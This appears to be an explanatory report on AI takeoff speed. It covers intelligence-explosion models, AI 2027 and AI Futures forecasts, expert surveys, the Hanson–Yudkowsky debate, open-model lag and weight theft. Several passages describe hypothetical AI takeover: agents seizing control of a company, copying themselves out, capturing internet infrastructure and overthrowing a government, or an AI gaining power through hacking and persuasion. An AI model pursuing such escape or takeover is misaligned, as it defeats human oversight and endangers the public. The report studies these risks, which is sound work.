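Christiano's argument describes a gradual move toward automated research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what could happen once AI can handle the entire development cycle without people. Such AI would choose research questions, design and run experiments, and build and test the resulting systems. Current systems do parts of this work, such as writing code and generating training data, but have more trouble with long and loosely defined tasks.

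The process then goes round in a loop:

1. A company uses its chips to run a large number of AI researchers.
2. They find better algorithms, so the same chips can run more of them, or more capable ones.
3. This larger or more capable workforce looks for the next improvement.
4. The next improvement is harder to find, because the researchers have already used the easier ideas.

Progress speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers, who take six months to double the efficiency of their own software, so that the same chips can run 20,000. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the one before, the second takes four and a half months and the third less than three and a half. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, take just under two years. If each doubling instead needs three times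 as much work as the one before, progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. The second doubling then takes nine months and the third more than thirteen.

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats a software explosion as the classic case and also considers feedback loops that run through chip design and manufacture. Software is the quickest of these routes because it needs no new factories. Eth and Davidson judged from past data that the software feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. This report later examines in more detail the evidence for that and the objection that researchers would run out of computing power for experiments.

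Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built a simple model with four uncertain quantities. The first is how much software progress speeds up when a company first deploys fully automated research. The second is how quickly further improvements get harder, and the third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. The fourth is how much less each researcher contributes when many work in parallel, since a thousand researchers do not finish a project a thousand times as quickly as one.

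Forethought's summary of *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives a chance of about 60 per cent that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which came from more chips as well as better software, so software alone would have to match the two together. If companies kept adding chips during the explosion, progress would be faster still.

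Whether this amounts to a takeoff in under a year depends on how many years of ordinary progress separate human-level AI from superintelligence. In the model, the chance of such a takeoff is more than half if the gap is three years and about one in five if it is ten.

For the upper end of the range, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a millionfold gain in software might mean. A company would go from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, to 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast. The gap in ability between each of these and the top human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one.

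Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them agreed that the limits of software were much more uncertain than the model assumed. The two had estimated these limits by asking people in interviews how much more efficient than the brain software could become. A wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions, so the 20 per cent may be too low.

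An earlier model by Davidson, from a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, covers a longer period, from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimated how much more "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with the quality of algorithms) this would require. According to Astral Codex Ten, his answer was that the transition would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Only that last year corresponds to the usual definition of a takeoff.

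### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives dates for the intermediate stages of a takeoff. Its leading company has AI that can do the work of the best human programmers by March 2027. By September, automated researchers are making roughly a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The company has a superintelligence by December, so this part of the takeoff lasts about nine months.

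Even at that speed, a takeoff could happen within hours only if superintelligence were just a few days of ordinary human research away. In the scenario it is many years of such research away, and most of the nine months pass before research reaches full speed. An AI that can write any program still has to learn which experiments are worth running and what their results mean, a skill forecasters call research taste, and it has to wait for the experiments to finish.

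The same group, now the AI Futures Project, published a more formal forecast, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next important milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human team without AI. The milestone after that is AI that is better than top experts at virtually every task.

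The original model estimated the date of the Automated Coder from the length of the programming tasks AI systems could complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they became dissatisfied with this method because it is unclear how long a task an AI would have to manage before it could replace programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. They came to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up the engineers at AI companies.

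Kokotajlo's own forecasts give an idea of the interval after automated coding. In April 2026 his median date for the Automated Coder was the middle of 2028. In August he gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). This suggests a gap of about half a year, but the dates come from different updates, and the difference between two medians is not a forecast of the interval itself. Superintelligence would take longer. By November, after an outside assessment of progress at Anthropic, the group expected the automated researcher in 2027 and gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028. The dates had moved a great deal, but the expected gap between stages was still months.

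The final stretch may take longer. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* points out that limits on training data make it easier to improve an AI within the human range than beyond it. An AI may also beat experts in a contest because it is vastly better at some parts of the task, while remaining incompetent at others. To do great science, it might need to fix many such weaknesses. The forecasts above assume that automated researchers would quickly find ways to do this, but there is little direct evidence about how hard it would be.

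### What AI researchers have said in surveys

Researchers in the wider field have given much slower forecasts. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts how soon human-level AI would lead to machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance within two years and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers a similar question about AI vastly better than humans at all professions. The medians were 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within thirty. In a 2022 repeat of the survey, the medians were 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty.

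A takeoff in months would fall well inside that first 10 per cent. The surveys by Grace and colleagues used a strict starting point, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and even from there the respondents thought superintelligence would probably take more than two years. But they were answering a brief question before AI did much research, and few of them had a model of automated research. Their answers are better evidence that short forecasts were unusual among experts than that those forecasts were wrong.

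People who study the question closely also disagree. In late November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recorded a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026). Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 per cent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would yield AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at around 20 per cent and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

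### Christiano in 2026

By then Christiano had given a forecast that sounded much less gradual than the 2018 essay. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one in three if AI developers did not slow down. Patel describes this superintelligence as powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano thought the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if companies went ahead at full speed.

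*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) outlines a scenario in which a group of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of it and copies itself outside. Billions of copies then take over infrastructure that depends on the internet, and finally the AIs overthrow the government. Christiano stressed that the timing was very uncertain, but thought all of this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months.

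Christiano's forecast is about when superintelligence will arrive, but it also implies something about the length of the takeoff. If today's systems are still short of human-level AI in the strict sense, and superintelligence arrives within a year, then getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes less than a year. His one-in-three forecast therefore implies a substantial probability of a takeoff lasting months. The other two thirds include slower takeoffs and takeoffs of any length that start later.

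Christiano has kept the mechanism from his earlier view. In the passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, his main short-term concern is that AI development is becoming "increasingly automated", which rapidly increases the amount and quality of the labour that goes into it. This is the crossover he described to Yudkowsky, in which weaker systems help to build stronger ones, and it requires no secret insight or unnoticed team. Mowshowitz comments that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016. But Christiano no longer expects people to adjust comfortably, and sees "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth.

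The expected four-year doubling of world output is much harder to defend. At 3 per cent growth a year, output rises by about 9 per cent in three years, so it would have to rise by another 83 per cent in the fourth year to double. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and doubled the economy soon afterwards, there would be no time for a slower doubling first. Critics had already noticed that, on Christiano's earlier view, human-level AI in 2030 would have required output to double between 2025 and 2028, and nothing suggested that it was about to.

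His economic prediction could still be right if superintelligence came soon but took many years to affect factories, transport and energy. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk now expect human-level AI soon but think large changes to the physical world are far off. She suggests measuring a takeoff by how many years of ordinary progress in physical technology fit into one calendar year. A long delay is less plausible in Christiano's scenario, because an AI that works through the internet could seize a great deal of power before anybody builds a new factory.

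Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect what they already have. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying they should stop "right now". He fears that China could steal a superintelligence, or the methods for building one, in the middle of an intelligence explosion. After such a theft, a company that saw its AI getting out of control could not slow down without falling behind whoever had the copy.

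## The case that no single AI could out-innovate the rest of the world

To take over the world, an AI has to become more capable than everyone else combined, and everyone else keeps improving too. An AI that becomes ten times better in a year still loses ground if its competitors become twenty times better. This is Hanson's main objection to foom. He accepts that AI could transform the economy very quickly, and has forecast much faster growth than most economists would, but he doubts that one project could get far ahead of all the others.

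### A race against many small improvements

In a November 2008 post called "AI Go Foom", Hanson reduced the argument he opposed to the claim that a system which grows faster eventually wins, however far behind it starts. He objected to it in several other posts in his collection with Yudkowsky. One describes an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. UberTool keeps the improvements secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

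The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. He had been right about the most powerful invention of the century years before almost anyone else, but his tools hadn't made his own team radically more productive. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a big community of builders and users. A secret project has hardly any users, so it misses most of the small insights.

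Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did too little to help people improve those tools. A computer mouse makes an engineer slightly faster but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves itself changes the system that does the inventing.

Hanson put the objection more sharply in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The rest of the world already tries as hard as it can to innovate, he argued, so it is unclear what would let one small project innovate faster than everyone else together. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but that helps people outside the project nearly as much as people inside it. Hanson thought a mind needs thousands of good modules, and that a much better innovator would need much better versions of most of them, which is more invention than a project the size of the Manhattan Project could manage. He compared the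 belief in a single superintelligence to the mistake of someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and involves iron, and who pictures a blacksmith forging an industry by himself. Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that still criticizes the same scenario, in which a small team with tiny resources discovers one big innovation in AI architecture.

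Later developments have weakened some of this argument. Language models learned to translate, write programs and do mathematics through one general training procedure, and improvements to that procedure raised many skills at once, so nobody had to perfect thousands of modules separately. The idea of a small team building the AI is also out of date. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the leading AI companies are spending more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

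The same paper gives a fairly direct answer to Hanson's question. Once AI reaches expert level at research, if it costs about as much to run as it does today, a single leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. UNESCO counted just under nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. So one company might match the world's human researchers through numbers alone, without any secret theory of intelligence. But several companies have chips on this scale, and the company would also have to out-innovate their AI researchers, which makes Hanson's objection much stronger.

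### Smaller advantages for each new leader

Hanson also argued from economic history in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), which divides the human past into three eras, each with a roughly steady growth rate. The last column below assumes a human generation of 25 years.

| Era | Time for the economy or population to double | Human generations per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 10,000 |
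| Farming | about 900 years | 36 |
| Industry | about 15 years | less than one |

Farming made growth about 250 times as fast, and industry made it about 60 times as fast again. If another such transition came, Hanson expected the world economy to double every week to month. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three weeks to three months.) If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he thought output would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear departure from the old trend, and might then grow a millionfold in two more years. Hanson was forecasting rapid change, and his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how widely the growth would spread.

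In *Outside View of Singularity*, a blog post from the same year, Hanson argues that the group that started each new era gained less over its neighbours than earlier groups had. Early humans displaced their rivals, who could not copy human genes. Hunters who lived near farmers could learn to farm. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, although Western Europe as a whole gained a great deal on everyone else.

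Hanson suggested three causes. People became better at sharing information, so a new idea could spread without its owners replacing everybody else. They also came to depend on one another over larger areas, and it is hard to displace one's trading partners. Finally, each doubling took fewer generations. If a pioneer's head start lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time, an early human lineage had thousands of generations in which to outbreed its neighbours, while an industrial country had less than one.

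This third cause could easily reverse. If the economy doubles every month and a new generation of AI takes a day, each doubling contains about thirty generations, nearly as many as in the farming era. Hanson acknowledged that the argument was sensitive to generation times and relied more on the other two causes. A commenter objected to those as well, arguing that anybody could watch a farmer or take a machine apart, but an AI whose code stays on its owner's server is very hard to copy.

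The pattern also comes from just two or three transitions, and historians still dispute what caused them. It seems to make a broad takeoff the natural first guess, but it is far from ruling out a local one. Hanson was more confident that a local takeoff wouldn't happen. In November 2008 he gave less than a 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10 per cent.

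### How fast one company would have to grow

In August 2026 Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. World output is roughly $125 trillion a year, so a company of this size has about one two-thousandth of it. Eleven doublings multiply a quantity by 2,048:

1/2,000 × 2¹¹ ≈ 1

A company that wanted to match the world within a week would therefore have to double every 15 hours, about 13,000 times as fast as the world economy, which has recently doubled about every 23 years. Changing the starting point does not affect the estimate much. Revenue overstates a company's output because much of it goes to suppliers of chips and electricity, but if the company's true share were only a quarter as large, it would need just two more doublings.

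Hanson's figure of sixty doublings was so much higher because he imagined an AI that started far less capable than one person and ended up stronger than billions of people. A large AI company has already completed most of those doublings, but so have its rivals, and they would keep growing during the takeoff.

| Time allowed to match the world | Doubling time needed if the rest of the world stands still | Doubling time needed if the rest of the world doubles every month |
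|---|---|---|
| One week | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| Four months | 11 days | 8 days |
| One year | 33 days | 16 days |
| Three years | 100 days | 23 days |

The right-hand column assumes that everyone else grows as Hanson expected in the next era. This hardly matters over a week, but over three years the rest of the world doubles 36 times, so the company has to double 47 times to catch up. A slow local takeoff therefore has to overcome Hanson's objection in full, because the whole world speeds up alongside the leader. A takeoff within a week avoids most of that competition but requires growth at a rate no economy has come near.

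### Output and power

Hanson measured capability by something like economic output because it seemed the simplest overall measure of what a system can do. Yudkowsky thought the better measure was how well a process searches for good designs, and he pointed out that knowledge turns into guns or machines only after many steps. He used early life as an example. The first molecules that copied themselves weighed far less than any mountain, yet every living thing descends from them. Replacing tons of these primitive replicators with a few dozen modern cells would have drastically reduced the total mass of life but advanced its evolution by billions of years.

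Kokotajlo made a similar argument from history in 2020, writing that a modest lead in technology, together with experience and diplomatic skill, can be enough to conquer a much larger society. His examples were Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who each won control over large populations with a few hundred or a few thousand men. Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Spain had better ships and steel, but its technological lead was small compared with the gap that an intelligence explosion might open.

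Smallpox killed a great many Aztecs, and tens of thousands of local allies fought beside Cortés, so Mexico is an imperfect example. The allies partly support Kokotajlo's argument, though, because an AI could also take power mainly by getting people to work for it. Albuquerque is a better example because no epidemic helped the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean. But Kokotajlo picked three famous successes, and a fair test would also count the expeditions that failed.

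The eleven doublings apply to an AI that outgrows the world economy. An AI that took control of the existing economy, through hacking, persuasion or a new weapon, would not need to match its output first. Output matters more afterwards, because someone still has to make replacement chips, run the power stations and repair the machines. Thousands of companies in many countries do that work, and an AI trying to move quickly would have to keep their workers working for it or be able to replace them.

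### Keeping the gains inside

Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed about what lets one competitor pull away from the others. In November 2008, Hanson listed conditions that affect the gap between competitors. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on one another's products keep it small. It widens when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added others, including differences between the competitors' designs and how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. They disagreed about which of these conditions would hold for AI.

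The most important reason is that ideas leak to rivals. Hanson pointed out in 2014 that a project that shares nothing also has no income, which leaves it less money to grow. This argument works better against a secret laboratory than against today's AI companies, which can sell one model and keep a stronger one for their own research. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research before outsiders noticed, because it uses the relevant systems internally first. Rivals may still learn the main ideas from employees who change jobs or from seeing that something works, and they can often use those ideas because the leading models are now so alike.

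Hanson also expected trade to keep competitors from getting far ahead of one another, because a company that buys from others makes its suppliers richer when it succeeds. Yudkowsky replied that copies of an AI could divide up work without contracts, patents or wages and share everything they learned. This is quite plausible for research and software. A million cooperating copies might supply most of the expertise that a company now buys, but they could not supply chips or electricity until they had their own factories and power stations.

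Bostrom replied by comparing the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between competing projects. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949, and the gap for other strategic technologies has mostly been a few months to a few years. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, a second project is unlikely to be taking off at the same time. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably take off together. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible.

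In a 2019 post, Kokotajlo argued that even a soft takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, because a lead of a fixed number of months is a bigger advantage when each month brings more progress. He later decided that one of the post's main arguments was flawed. His reasoning about leads holds only if the lead stays the same number of months as progress speeds up. But AI could also speed up copying, reverse engineering and spying, in which case the lead would shrink.

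A large lead can also go unused. For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and had a very large share of the world's industry, but it did not take over the world. An AI with different aims, or a government that thought its lead was about to end, might be less restrained.

### Large jumps in past technologies

The history of technology offers some evidence about how often a breakthrough could put one project far ahead. AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends, such as the size of ships, the height of buildings and the power of explosives, and looked for sudden departures from each. It found ten that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, measured by the earlier trend, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at a much higher temperature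 than any known before.

Large jumps therefore happen, but they are uncommon. The true rate is probably lower than these figures suggest, because the researchers chose many of the trends from those people had proposed as examples of sudden progress. Most of the jumps also did little to change the balance of power. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was far larger than any earlier ship but lost money for its owners. A jump could produce a foom only if it occurred in something that improves almost everything else.

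This evidence counts mainly against Byrnes's view that a missing insight will suddenly produce superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion made up of small improvements that come faster and faster, because that process could follow a smooth curve and never show the kind of jump AI Impacts was looking for.

Hanson's view of progress led him to conclude that it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he said that people would understand the problem better later and that resources spent now had other uses. His advice is sensible if AI improves broadly and somebody always has a slightly weaker system to learn from, but it would be disastrous if a single AI could rapidly outpace the rest of the world.

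### How closely rivals follow

The AI industry itself is the best place to check whether knowledge still spreads quickly. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run the models. Others, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep the weights of their strongest models secret. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

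Other measurements give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. It also reports that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though the gap tends to widen again each time a closed developer releases a new model.

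For each important open release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. Several leading open models were two to six months behind on the day they came out. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open model and was 93 days behind, simply because 29 more days had passed. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

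These figures probably understate the lag. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and tests whose questions developers have not seen tend to show larger gaps than public benchmarks. The lag is also longer in computer security, where a lead might be especially dangerous. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best open model of October 2026 with the closed models of six or seven months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI safety institute had put the gap at four to seven months.

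A leading company's nearest rival is usually another closed developer, and the gap between them is even smaller. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Three companies with huge numbers of chips were nearly level, at least in what they had released. This is much better evidence for Hanson's side of the argument than anything available in 2008.

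This evidence comes from a time when the leading companies sell access to their best or nearly best models. Followers can study those models and train their own on the answers, a method called distillation. A company that believed an intelligence explosion had begun might stop releasing its new systems, and followers would then probably fall further behind.

### Stealing the leader's model

Theft could keep rivals close behind the leader even if it published nothing. A trained AI is a file, so it can be copied in a way that a skilled human workforce can't. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and a fast office connection of one gigabit a second could send it out in a little over two hours. The thief would then have the same AI workforce that the leader had that day.

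A stolen copy of the leader's model goes out of date as quickly as the leader improves. If a year of progress takes a week, a copy stolen a month ago is about four years behind, unless the thief has enough chips to continue the work at the same speed. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the leading American company's model in February 2027, but China remains behind because it has less computing power to run the model on. Stolen methods may be more valuable than stolen weights, because a method for building better models stays useful after the first copy is obsolete. A thief with plenty of chips and regular access to the leader's research could stay only weeks behind.

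### When a four-month lead would be decisive

At today's pace, a four-month lead is too small for anyone to defeat the rest of the world. It inconveniences the company that is behind, whose customers get a somewhat weaker model, and by the time that company catches up, the leader has moved ahead by about the same amount. Cloutier and colleagues describe recent open models as capable of much of the coding and other work that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

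The same four-month lead could be worth far more during an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues estimate from past rates of software progress that fully automated research might speed up tenfold in about a year and a half, if no other obstacle slowed it down. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Suppose the pace rises by the same percentage each month and a rival follows exactly the same path four months later. The leader's advantage would grow from four months of progress at today's pace to about two and a half years' worth after eighteen months. If research reached the speed in *AI 2027*, a year of progress every week, a four-month lead would be worth about seventeen years of progress.

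Two and a half years is a very large gap in AI. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems in 2023 could complete research tasks that take a human expert a few seconds, while the best systems now complete tasks that take hours or days. They suggest a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one in this way, for instance in cyberspace.

The leader must still use its advantage before the rival catches up. If both sides progress at the same rate, the leader will reach superintelligence four months before the rival, whether the process takes three weeks or three years. Four months might be plenty of time to break into a rival's data centres and ruin its training runs, but it isn't enough to build a chip factory. To grow from one two-thousandth of world output to the size of the world economy in that time, the leading company would have to double its output every eleven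 days.

A four-month lead is likely to be decisive if progress is much faster than today and a superintelligence can use software to stop its rivals or take over their computers. It probably isn't decisive if progress stays near its present pace, or if power depends on factories and other physical equipment. Nor is it decisive if rivals can copy the leader's methods within days. In computer security, defenders may have help from AI only slightly weaker than the attacker's, and they have the advantage of being allowed to inspect their own systems.

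### Erdil's doubts about a software explosion

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a different reason to doubt that one project will pull far ahead of the others. In the discussion that Patel recorded, Erdil gave a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation. He said he disagreed with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about what he called a software-only singularity, an explosion on a roughly fixed stock of chips and outside data. To matter as much as Kokotajlo expects, the improvement would have to continue through many factors of ten, enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months.

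Erdil thinks the present evidence is too weak to give that a high probability, and he put it at 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years. Kokotajlo agreed that there was some uncertainty about how much progress would accelerate. But he expected that weaknesses such as today's models' need for large amounts of data would disappear fairly quickly once AI companies had fully automated their research.

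If Erdil is right that progress needs more chips and more data from the world, a leading company still depends on the wider economy. It has to wait for factories it doesn't own and collect experience from customers and laboratories, and its rivals can buy from many of the same suppliers. This dependence supports Hanson's conclusion better than the claim that minds consist of thousands of separate modules does. A company or country could still win by controlling most of the chips.

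Erdil's own forecast has shortened a lot. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu discussed the view that human-level AI was another three decades away, and his median of 2040 is less than half as far off. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He and Kokotajlo also agreed that 20 per cent and 50 per cent are not very far apart when the outcome would be so extreme. Anyone who accepts Erdil's figure still has to plan for a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years.

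The three positions now differ mainly over questions of fact that people could, in principle, answer. Does a small improvement in the design of a mind produce a huge gain in ability, as Yudkowsky infers from the difference between chimpanzees and humans, or did most of that gain come from what humans learned from one another? Can designers find improvements that evolution could not reach? Once AI does the research, does progress on a fixed stock of chips keep accelerating, and does each round of improvement take hours, weeks or months? A takeoff within weeks requires very favourable answers to all of these questions, but a takeoff over a year or two could happen even with slower rounds. Hanson could accept most of those answers and still be right that no single AI would leave the others behind, as long as knowledge spreads faster than the leader can pull ahead. If it doesn't, the outcome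 depends on how quickly a superintelligence with a few months' lead could use that lead to take control of the physical world.

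## What the gap between chimpanzees and humans shows

The human and chimpanzee lineages split roughly six or seven million years ago. The two species' brains still share the same basic plan, but humans have been to the Moon, and the survival of wild chimpanzees depends on which forests humans leave standing. Yudkowsky treats this as evidence that a modest change in the design of a mind can lead to an enormous change in power. People on all sides of the takeoff debate cite this example, mainly because nobody has another case in which one kind of mind became so much more powerful than the others.

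### The village idiot and Einstein

In his May 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky drew two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the village idiot to Einstein. On the scale he thinks matters for AI, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, and Yudkowsky calls any genetic differences between them "engine tweaks". The chimpanzee's design differs much more from theirs. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right.

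A month after the essay, Yudkowsky described a map of mind space, the set of all possible mind designs. All human minds fit into one tiny dot on it, because members of a species that reproduces sexually can't differ much in design. Most of the map is minds unlike any that evolution has produced. He pointed out that people share the enzyme ATP synthase with plants and bacteria, and suggested that two AIs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. One reader objected that a shared part is little evidence of overall likeness, since *Hamlet* is more like a Russian novel than like an English restaurant menu, even though nearly every English document contains the word "the".

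Yudkowsky used the map, which has no time axis, to warn people against assuming that AIs would think like humans. We also can't tell from the size of mind space which part of it developers will reach. So far, by training on human writing, they have built systems much more humanlike than a mind picked at random from the map would be.

The argument about speed depends on the scale and on the assumption that AI moves along it at a steady rate. AI then takes a long time to get from the mouse to the village idiot and very little to get from the village idiot to Einstein. Suppose the first stretch is 100 units long and takes 50 years, and the second is one unit long. The second stretch takes six months, or 18 days if research is ten times as fast by then. AI could cross the human range in a day at the old pace only if that range were about 18,000 times shorter than the stretch below it. The diagram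 has no units, so we can't use it to work out whether the ratio is 10, 100 or 18,000.

Even a small change to a mind might take a very long time to find. Similarly, a wrong combination for a safe may differ from the right one by two digits, but a burglar who doesn't know which two could spend all night on it.

The closest the essay comes to a claim about time is a short calculation. If an important insight takes five minutes, someone who sleeps eight hours a day has time for 5,760 a month. Yudkowsky grants that humans can't use their brains this efficiently, but the calculation also leaves out time spent waiting for experiments.

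### How close the two designs are

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and a chimpanzee's about 0.4. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel put the human total at 86 billion neurons, about as many as one would expect in a primate brain that size. Estimates for chimpanzees are around 28 billion. So the human brain is made of much the same material as the chimpanzee's but has roughly three times as much of it, which fits Yudkowsky's view that the step in design was small.

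Size can't be the whole explanation, though. Long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the cortex, more than twice as many as humans, but no technology. A threefold increase in size hasn't had such a dramatic effect in AI either. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had more than a hundred times as many adjustable numbers as GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor. It was much better, but the improvement was far smaller than the difference between an ape and a human.

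The genetic evidence is harder to interpret, because humans and chimpanzees differ by about 1 per cent or by more than 10 per cent, depending on what one counts. When geneticists compared the first draft of the chimpanzee genome with the human one in 2005, about 1.2 per cent of the letters they could line up were different. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) produced far more complete genomes for six ape species, including the repetitive regions that earlier comparisons had left out. With these regions included, more than a tenth of one ape's genome has no simple one-to-one match in another's.

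Neither figure measures how different the brains are. Much of the extra difference is repetitive DNA that probably has little effect on thinking, but changing a single letter in the right place can matter a great deal. The gene ARHGAP11B, which only humans have, began as a partial copy of an older gene about five million years ago, and a later change of one letter gave it a new function in the growing brain. In 2020 researchers reported that marmoset fetuses with this gene grew a larger cortex, which started to fold as a human cortex does. A gene can have such a large effect because it controls growth. If the cells that produce neurons divide one more time, the brain ends up with about twice as many neurons.

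This supports half of Yudkowsky's argument. Small edits can have big effects, so a short list of edits might separate a chimpanzee's brain from a human's. But evolution took about 240,000 generations, at 25 years each, to find and keep the right ones. We can't infer much from the length of the list about how long a programmer would need to find similar improvements in an AI.

### Differences among humans

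Two people's DNA differs at only about one letter in a thousand, so Yudkowsky is right that humans are closer to one another than to chimpanzees. But the AI researcher Katja Grace rejects the conclusion that AI will cross the human range quickly. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she describes a yard of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some can do several hundred miles an hour and others barely move. The slow ones have broken fuel tanks, but nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already gone into them. By contrast, somebody who is building a car from nothing and has just got it to roll at walking pace shouldn't conclude that it will soon be as fast as a rocket.

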